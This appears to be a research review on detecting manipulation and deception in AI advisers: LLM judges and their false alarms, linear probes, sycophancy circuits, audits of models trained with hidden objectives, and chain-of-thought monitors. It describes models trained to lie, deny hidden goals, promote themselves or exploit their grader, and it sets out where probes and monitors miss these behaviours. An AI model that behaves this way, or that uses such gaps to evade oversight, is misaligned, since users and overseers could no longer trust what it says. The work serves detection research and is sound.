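| GPT-5.4 | The category | 82% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten categories | 82% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | No categories | 73% | 10% |
| o3 | The category | 78% | 10% |
| o3 | All ten categories | 67% | 13% |
| o3 | No categories | 48% | 3% |

All three judges did best when they knew the category. An auditor can ask directly about a category, such as covert advertising, only if they already suspect it.

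Giving the two GPT models the list of all ten categories seems to have made them raise more flags without making them more accurate at telling which cases to flag. GPT-4.1's hit rate was 62 points above its false-alarm rate with the list and 61 points above it without the list. For GPT-5.4, the gap was 61 points with the list and 63 without.

Newer models and reasoning models were not clearly better. GPT-5.4 is much more recent than GPT-4.1 but missed more of the planted behaviour in all three settings. The reasoning model o3 missed over half of it when given no categories, while Claude Opus 4, another reasoning model, caught 98 per cent but also flagged 66 per cent of the honest replies. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of a third such model, QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained away manipulative replies as harmless.

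Some of the false alarms may have been correct detections. A small model can make a false claim or a show of authority without being told to, and a judge that flagged it would have been scored as wrong. This doesn't explain the misses, because the planted behaviour was present and meant to be obvious.

The researchers also trained simpler software to recognise each category from numerical summaries of the text. It did very well on the topics it was trained on, but often failed when the same behaviour appeared on another topic. For example, it had apparently learned to recognise Mercedes advertising rather than advertising in general.

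The language models may have had a similar shortcut. A judge that flagged any lavish praise of one brand would have done well on covert advertising, because the honest replies were ordinary answers. It would also have flagged an adviser who sincerely thought Mercedes made the best cars, but the test did not include one.

### When manipulation is rare

To find out how a judge would do when far fewer than half of the replies are manipulative, Srivastav and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate its precision, the share of flagged cases that are in fact manipulative:

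precision = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

Suppose GPT-4.1 checks 10,000 replies for a known category, and 1 per cent of them are manipulative. It flags 88 of the 100 manipulative replies if its hit rate is 88 per cent, and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones if its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. Only 88 of its 1,078 flags, or about 8 per cent, are correct. On the balanced test set, about 90 per cent would be correct.

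Catching the remaining 12 manipulative replies would hardly raise the share of flags that are right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. At this base rate, o3 with no categories has the highest precision of the judges in the table, at about 14 per cent, but it would miss 52 of the 100 manipulative replies.

Even a perfect score on this test set can't show that a judge is good enough. When told what to look for, GPT-4.1 caught every case of invented consensus and flagged none of the 200 honest replies. But a judge that wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of honest replies would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 200. If 1 per cent of replies contained invented consensus, only about 40 per cent of that judge's flags would be right. Researchers would need to test judges on thousands of honest replies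 to rule this out.

The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real base rate. Srivastav and colleagues looked for the ten behaviours in publicly available models. They wrote five prompts per category that were likely to provoke the behaviour, and each of the three models they tried showed it at least once. This shows that the behaviours occur, but not how often or whether there is an aim behind them. In one of their examples of emotional manipulation, Grok 3 mocked a user for ordering a family-size pizza, which was unkind but may not have been an attempt to steer the user.

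The base rate also depends on which conversations an auditor chooses to check. If a whistleblower reports that a bank's chatbot has instructions to sell fund A, the auditor can limit the check to that chatbot's conversations about funds. If half of those are manipulative, about 90 per cent of the same judge's flags will be correct.

An auditor can also compare how often GPT-4.1 flags each chatbot's replies, instead of relying on single flags. If one chatbot manipulates savers in every conversation about funds and another never does, GPT-4.1 would flag about 88 per cent of replies from the first and 10 per cent from the second. A small sample would show the difference. If the first chatbot manipulated only one saver in a hundred, the rates would be 10.8 and 10 per cent, and the auditor would need more than 20,000 replies from each chatbot for a good chance of detecting the difference. Both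 chatbots would also have to answer the same questions, since a judge may raise more false alarms on some topics than on others.

### Asking about intentions first

Another way of prompting a judge, called intent-aware prompting, produced far fewer false alarms in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025). The judge first summarises what each speaker seems to be trying to achieve, then reads these summaries along with the conversation and decides whether the assistant is manipulative.

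Language models played both the assistants and the users in the simulated conversations. The users faced eight kinds of decision, from what to have for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. Just under a fifth of the assistants had instructions to lead the user to a decision that went against the user's goals and was bad for both the user and society. The rest had instructions to support the user's goals.

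When the judge answered yes or no, it missed 73 per cent of the malicious assistants and flagged 15 of the 6,520 honest ones. When it rated manipulation from 0 to 10, and the researchers set the cut-off at 2, it missed 20 per cent of the malicious assistants and flagged 129 of the honest ones, or 2 per cent. If 1 per cent of assistants were malicious, these figures imply that about 54 per cent of the "yes" verdicts would be correct, compared with about 29 per cent of the flags based on ratings.

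These results are much better than those of Srivastav and colleagues, but the task was probably easier. The malicious assistants argued against what the user wanted and the honest ones went along with it, so a judge could have done well just by flagging disagreement. Such a judge would miss a chatbot that flatters the saver about fund A, and would flag an honest one that tells her to reconsider. Consistent with judges flagging disagreement, 60 of the 129 false alarms came from the question about reporting wrongdoing, where an honest assistant might well warn the user about the risks.

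The researchers also say the cut-off of 2 worked best, so a cut-off chosen in advance might do worse on new conversations. The two models that judged the conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, had also generated them.

Malicious assistants that planned their strategy before speaking got lower manipulation ratings and were more successful. In the shortest conversations, simulated users accepted their advice 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for assistants that did not plan. With one more exchange, the figures were 36 and 6 per cent. Assistants that did not plan tended to contradict the user directly, which made them easier to notice and resist. Every user was a model, so it is unclear whether people would respond the same way.

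### Tactics and changes of belief

Both tests scored judges against the instructions researchers had given the adviser. Shen and colleagues instead compared judges' ratings with how the listener's own ratings changed. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains the conversations of the 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. For example, a person who wanted to know whether to start investing rated, from 0 to 100, the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They then talked to the chatbot for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

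For the four automated methods that failed to track belief shift, GPT-4o scored nine measures in all, such as whether the chatbot used any unethical strategy and how truthful it was. Eight of them had correlations with the size of the shift between −0.05 and 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

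Shen and colleagues point out that these methods may still be good at identifying tactics, the task they were built for. The near-zero correlations could also partly reflect errors in GPT-4o's ratings. Smith and colleagues, whose DISARM interface uses PUPPET's tactics, found little agreement between a language model's labels and people's labels for the tactics in a reply. The comparison also counted shifts in either direction, so a person who moved away from the chatbot's advice counted the same as one who moved toward it.

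Shen and colleagues then asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. Predicted and actual shifts had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Telling the models about the person's background and personality made little consistent difference.

The predictions were less useful than these correlations suggest. Beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been off by the same amount. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was off by 14.3 points on average, and the others by 15.6 to 16.6. Some of the correlation may also have come from the starting ratings, because a person who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

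A better predictor could help a company find the conversations that influence people most, but it would not separate manipulation from good advice.

### The European ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the techniques have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to decisions that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A model that judges transcripts can provide evidence about the techniques used. The PUPPET results suggest that this evidence is a poor guide to how far the advice influenced anyone, and a transcript may not show whether the user came to harm.

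Srivastav and colleagues argue that the ban assumes an ability to detect manipulation that nobody yet has, and that it will remain unenforceable until someone specifies what reliable detection would involve. Their figures support this for routine monitoring. A regulator that used GPT-4.1 as in the example above would have to investigate more than a thousand flagged replies to find 88 manipulative ones. Because most flags would be wrong, it could not fairly penalise a company on the basis of a flag alone.

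Calling the whole ban "unenforceable" seems too strong. The ban applies to systems, so a regulator doesn't have to prove from the wording of any particular reply that it was manipulative. If the regulator can get the operator's instructions to the chatbot, it can check them for an order to push fund A. If it can run the chatbot itself, it can move the commission from fund A to fund B and see whether the chatbot starts recommending fund B. Even an unreliable judge could help the regulator choose which chatbots to examine this way.

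Enforcement would be harder if a model's manipulative tendency came from training rather than from written instructions, or if a chatbot manipulated only a few vulnerable users. Regulators also lack an agreed standard of honest behaviour to compare a chatbot with. Srivastav and colleagues had such a standard in their experiment because they could switch the manipulation off, but they note that the line between helpful persuasion and covert manipulation often depends on the user and the situation.

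### Models that receive advice

A model that shops or invests for someone has to account for other people's motives itself. Wu and colleagues tested models as listeners in three experiments. The first used a version of Watson and Morgan's game, in which two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. The second player had harder images and saw either a number the first player had sent as advice or, without the first player's knowledge, the first player's own answer.

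GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards observed answers than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared rewards than when the players competed. Asking the models to reason step by step made them rely more on both kinds of information. In three of four cases, they then moved more than 60 per cent of the way to the other player's number. People had moved 34 per cent of the way for advice and 37 per cent for observed answers.

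The next experiment reused the recommendations and the range of recommenders and payments from Oktar and colleagues' research on people. Ten language models rated the recommended products, how much they trusted each recommender and how attractive each payment was. Wu and colleagues put the ratings of trust and payment into the rational model of vigilance and compared its output with the language models' product ratings.

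| Models | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| o1 and o3-mini (reasoning models) | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.33 |
| Three small models | 0.29 to 0.61 |

DeepSeek-R1's low average combines very different results from two ways of asking. Its correlation was 0.79 when the recommendation was for the model itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation. A saver who asked it about her adviser would be in the position of that user.

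These correlations measure whether a model's judgements are consistent with its own views about the people and payments. A model that trusted strangers far too much could still score highly, as long as it trusted friends even more. The payment was also obvious, as it was in the original experiment on people.

The final experiment used material closer to what a model would find online. Wu and colleagues took the transcripts of 300 randomly chosen sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand and product names. Three models rated the quality of each product, how much the channel gained from the sponsorship, and how trustworthy the channel was. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

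The researchers then ended each prompt with a reminder that began "Consider the motivations for why the YouTube channel is recommending the product" and told the model to pay particular attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all twelve combinations, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. The highest correlation was 0.31, far below the results for the simple recommendations. Even with the reminder, the rational model fitted the longest transcripts less well than the shortest ones, which suggests that other information distracted the models from the channel's motives.

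The low correlations don't prove that the models believed the advertisements. A transcript contains facts about the product, and a language model that judged quality from those facts would differ from a rational model that considers only trust and payment. Every channel also had a paid sponsorship, so the incentives probably varied much less than in the previous experiment, which tends to weaken correlations. Nobody had independently measured how good the products were, so the experiment can't show whether the models were too trusting.

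### Good and bad advice during a task

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Collins and colleagues (2026) used tasks with right and wrong outcomes so they could measure how much an adviser helped or harmed. The paper has changed a great deal between versions. The March 2026 version uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

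Five models each attempted ten puzzles, alone and with advice from each of the models. The adviser knew the solution and had instructions either to help the player or to make it fail. The player knew only that the advice might or might not be useful. Players solved 88 per cent of the puzzles on average with a helpful adviser and 37 per cent with a malicious one.

Skill at the puzzle did not protect a model from bad advice. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both solved nearly every puzzle alone, but with a malicious adviser GPT-5 solved about 88 per cent and Grok 4 Fast only about a quarter. When the researchers warned the players that the adviser might be malicious, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as it had alone, while Grok 4 Fast still did much worse.

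GPT-5's result doesn't show that it could tell good advice from bad, because it could solve every puzzle alone and could have done just as well by ignoring all advice. Robinson and colleagues designed their vigilance score so that a model could not do well that way, but this did not work for GPT-5 because it didn't need help with any of the puzzles.

The amount of reasoning a model wrote was a possible sign of bad advice. Models wrote more when they resisted bad advice than when they solved the same puzzle alone, and less when they followed the advice and failed. The abstract of the March version suggests instead that models reason more under malicious advice even when it persuades them. If the detailed results are right, a sudden increase in reasoning would alert an operator to attacks the model was resisting, but not to those that succeeded.

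The October 2026 version moves the puzzles to an appendix and reports three tasks that are more realistic. The model had to find a safe download link among real scam websites, choose the best of several second-hand goods, or pick the safest of four software changes. The six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, were newer than those in the March version.

All six models still did much worse with a malicious adviser. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest success rate, 23 per cent compared with 69 per cent when it worked alone, although GPT-5 had been the most robust model on the puzzles. The tasks are too different to say whether OpenAI's newer model is less vigilant. The figures for individual models also rest on few trials, and the instructions for the website task described it as a game, which might have made the models less careful about viruses.

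The researchers tried two remedies, a prompt warning the model that the adviser might be malicious and a "vigilance harness". The harness accepts or rejects advice based on the model's own estimate of how well an action would turn out. The researchers set the threshold for accepting advice according to how well the model did on its own.

| Remedy | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
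|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The models succeeded 71 per cent of the time with no adviser. Unlike the experiments that warned people, this one had all four groups: good and bad advisers, each with and without a warning. The warning cut the harm from bad advice by 18 points and the benefit of good advice by 16. It made the models less likely to follow advice in general, with little sign that they had become better at telling good advisers from bad ones.

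The harness protected models better, but in the same way. With it, both results were close to the 71 per cent that models achieved alone, so it made them behave almost as if they had no adviser. That is useful if most advisers are malicious, but it wastes good advice if most are honest.

The models had the information they needed to be more selective. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to estimate how well each option would turn out, they gave an average value of −0.47 to the options malicious advisers recommended and +0.54 to those helpful advisers recommended. All six models distinguished between the two, but they often chose the bad option when an adviser argued for it.

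A harness with a fixed, lower threshold of 0.5 made better use of these estimates on two of the tasks. In the choice of second-hand goods, success with bad advice rose from 22 to 58 per cent, while success with good advice stayed about the same, at 93 per cent. In the software task, success rose from 41 to 55 per cent with bad advice and from 98 to 100 per cent with good advice. With the harness, models rejected bad advice more often without rejecting good advice, which the warning had not achieved.

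It did not work for the websites. The models gave low values to almost everything, including the safe links, so the harness also rejected much of the good advice, and success with good advice fell from 83 to 33 per cent.

Even where the harness worked, it assessed the option rather than the adviser. A model choosing a fund for the saver could use it to reject fund A because of the fee, whether the adviser was earning a commission or had misread the fee table. That would protect her money this time, but she still wouldn't know whether to trust the adviser about something the model couldn't value itself.

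## Evidence from inside the model

Two chatbots could recommend fund A in the same words, one because its instructions required it and the other because it misread the fee table. A judge that read only the text could not tell them apart, but the computations that produced the words would differ. Researchers can record these computations in a language model, which they can't do with a human adviser. They need the model's files, which a saver using her bank's chatbot doesn't have. Only the developer has them, unless it has published them (an "open-weight" model).

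### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns these numbers into a single score. Researchers build a probe in four steps.

1. They collect answers that they believe are honest and answers that they believe are deceptive, and record the activations for each, usually at one layer.
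2. They fit a direction, which is a set of weights that makes the weighted sum of the activations high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. The simplest way is to subtract the average honest activations from the average deceptive ones.
3. They score new answers with the same weights: score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where the a's are activations and the w's are weights. The score for a whole answer is often the average over its tokens.
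4. They set a threshold using honest answers. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, they choose the score that only one honest answer in a hundred exceeds.

The second step finds whatever separates the two groups, which may not be deception. If every deceptive answer followed an instruction to lie, the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction. *Rift* (2026), for instance, reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies perfectly in four other languages, but it tested only small models that had been told to lie. In a supplementary check in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), changing the prompt shifted one model's probe score as much as changing the answer's label did.

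Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an answer, a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive answers when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent.

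### From instructed lies to trained ones

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the probe that many later studies start from. They trained it on simple facts that the model completed when told to be either honest or deceptive. On other kinds of deception, the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

They also reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the published code had set the threshold using scores for single tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers caught on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. If 1 per cent of answers were deceptive, about 43 per cent of the answers the corrected probe flagged would be deceptive. That figure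 assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 1 per cent, which may not hold for honest mistakes in advice, such as misreading a fee table, because the threshold was set using honest replies to everyday requests.

Liars' Bench, a collection of tests from late 2025, includes lies from models instructed or trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that this kind of probe did little better than chance on many of the collection's tests. However, some of the labels may be wrong. In one part of the collection, the answer key conflicted with an automated check for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the supposedly honest answers.

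Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One subtly promoted itself over rival AI models. Another assumed every user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but said it knew nothing about the user's gender. The table compares detectors on these models and on models merely instructed to lie about trivia. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

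| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Its scores still contained some information about lying, but a threshold set on everyday replies no longer separated the lies from the honest denials.

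More varied training data seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations. Some of the probes took input from many layers and tokens at once. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its true denial of a goal it didn't have. The most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.91.

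The eighth model most resembles the commissioned adviser. When its instructions described the user as a business customer, it steered questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional provider, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of these false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. With free-tier customers, the model gave normal advice and also denied having the goal. The probe flagged almost none of those denials, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" what it tells these customers.

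A much simpler method did as well across the eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was again 0.91. Both results may also overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had already detected in the model's written reasoning.

### What counts as a deceptive example

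A probe is no more trustworthy than the labels used to test it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

A learned reflex can look like a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a similar case in which a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or just acquired a habit of harsher wording. Both explanations are also possible for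 the chatbots that described unsponsored books flatly.

A model may also be role-playing. The MASK benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. In one case, a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the denial as a scene that described the agent's ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction.

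The prompt may instead change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They think it had probably adopted the belief, in which case its false statement was sincere.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, statements the model itself takes to be false. Examples are much easier to find this way, but someone still has to establish what the model believes, and the method misses a misleading pitch made entirely of true statements. An auditor might get round that second problem by asking a direct question. A chatbot that has left out the commission on fund A must then either disclose it or say something false.

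Cooney and colleagues instead used models' written reasoning to check what the models believed. They also tested whether those beliefs affected tasks that didn't mention them, as in the French translation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that explicit reasoning is good evidence for current models, but any deception missing from that reasoning would be labelled honest. Cooney and colleagues recognise that testing is circular in a related way, because researchers can only test detectors on lies they already have some way of detecting.

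A third reply is that a detector can be useful without identifying deception exactly. An auditor could still use a probe that responds to misbehaviour in general to decide where to look. Cooney and colleagues find this plausible, but think current probes fall far short of supporting a claim such as "this model almost certainly has no hidden goal".

Advice may be easier to label than most behaviour, because researchers can change which option earns a commission and see whether the model switches its recommendation to match. A switch would rule out most honest errors, but it wouldn't show whether the model is planning or acting on a trained reflex.

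### Internal signs of sycophancy

When a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a model agrees, the model may lack the correct information, or it may detect the error and agree anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tried to distinguish these cases in twelve open-weight models by studying attention heads, which move information between tokens.

In every model, many of the heads that responded most strongly to isolated false statements also responded most strongly when a user asserted something false. Switching off these shared heads in Google's small Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads apparently made the model less likely to agree with a user's false claims but were not needed for judging isolated statements.

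Many of the same heads were also active when models followed an instruction to lie. Internally, then, sycophancy on factual questions looks more like lying than like honest error. An honest error should lack the signal that something is wrong, because the model hasn't detected a mistake. This finding describes averages across many trivia questions, so it can't be used to classify a single reply.

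Agreement on matters of opinion used some of the same heads as agreement with factual errors, but the pattern of activity was almost unrelated, as one might expect when there is no fact to get wrong. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether one probe could detect both kinds. The models first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, then either held firm or gave in when the user pushed back. A probe trained on factual cases had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions in a Gemma model, but only 0.61 in a Llama model. A sycophancy probe that works on one model may therefore need to be retrained or replaced for another.

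These probes might also be detecting agreement rather than sycophancy, because every sycophantic answer in the experiment sided with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* addresses this by including cases in which the user was right. It found that sycophantic and genuine agreement looked alike in a model's early layers but separated in later ones, while flattering praise was distinct throughout. The user can't tell the two kinds of agreement apart from the reply, since both use the words "you're right".

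Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report an even larger gap between text and internals. They compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations. A classifier using the replies identified the right kind 57.8 per cent of the time, while the activations separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. But the situations may also have differed between the three kinds, so the activations could partly reflect the model's input rather than why it agreed.

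### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

An auditor can investigate what a model is trying to do overall instead of scoring single answers. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to satisfy its reward model's preferences, even mistaken ones, and not to admit this objective. A reward model is the automated grader that scores answers during training. The model also catered to preferences that its training hadn't rewarded, which Cooney and colleagues consider some of the best evidence that a trained model has really adopted an objective.

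Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, but the fourth could only talk to it. The comparison can't show how much the internals helped, because the successful teams had the training data too.

A larger set of audits suggests that investigators still need good questions even when they have access to a model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue,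 raised this to 58.0 per cent.

Tools that read or altered the models' activations did less well. On one group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, and on another they made almost no difference. Some useful evidence went unused because the investigator couldn't separate it from noise or didn't work out what it meant. Flattery and self-promotion were easy to find by conversation alone, since they appeared in ordinary replies. The reported success rates don't include false alarms, because every model had something to find. An investigator with ten guesses might also have "found" something in an honest model.

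### Reasoning traces and confessions

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their aim is sometimes explicit in this reasoning trace. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, a judge that read the traces of the models trained to lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above that of the probes. Part of this advantage arose because the researchers had kept only lies where the model's belief was clear from the trace.

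Traces reveal instructions much better than they reveal incidental influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven models tasks such as choosing a flight or rating a job candidate, and added an irrelevant detail that changed the models' answers. In one version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. In the other, the detail was only a passing remark or pattern.

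A monitor that knew which detail to look for found that detail's influence in 60 to 94 per cent of the traces when the model had an instruction. Without an instruction, the rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower on two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower on a third, and about the same on the fourth. Detection improved when a model had to reason through several steps to connect the detail to its choice, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases.

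If a model mentions an order to sell fund A in its reasoning trace, that is strong evidence of a hidden aim. But a trace that covers only fees and returns is weak evidence that nothing else influenced the advice, particularly if the model's preference came from training or from the saver's own remarks.

Models' confessions can be false as well. Cooney and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, and 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers were false confessions. For two Qwen models, the figure was at most 2.5 per cent. Cooney and colleagues also tested a version of Llama with a real hidden objective, modelled on the one from the audit by Marks and colleagues. Its answers correctly disclosed that it had a hidden objective, but falsely denied that it had been trained to exploit its grader's biases and falsely claimed that it had a secret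 plan to take over the world.

### Probes on advice to users

Most of these tests used trivia, isolated facts, games or direct questions about a model's goals. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary advice. They made six models choose a side on 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to report an employer's fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. In fresh conversations, they then presented the models with a user who leaned one way or the other and wanted help thinking the question through.

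When the user leaned towards the side the model opposed, 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent when the user and model agreed. Eighty-five per cent of all the one-sidedly critical replies never mentioned that the model had a view.

The researchers could examine the internals of three of the models. One, Ministral, followed the user's lean on public policy almost perfectly, so its replies revealed little about its own choice. A probe still identified its side with 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 per cent. This resembles finding that a sycophant privately disagrees, although a forced choice may not amount to a belief.

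Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether this internal signal affected what the models said, by pushing the activations against each model's own side while it helped a user with a decision. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive scores favour the model's own side, Qwen's average reply moved from 1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, but those of the third model, Muse, barely moved. A random push of the same size had little effect. When a user asked only for the best case for one side, the models argued it at nearly full strength with or without the push. The models' own views therefore influenced their help with decisions but not the arguments they wrote on request.

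This kind of lean is closer to sincere bias than to advice given for a commission. The experiment doesn't show that the models chose their words to change anyone's mind, and none of them had anything to gain from the user's choice. The Bird Labs model did have something to sell, but Hollinsworth and colleagues probed its denials, not its recommendations. Neither experiment compared the internals of a model that recommends fund A for a commission with those of a model that recommends it by mistake.
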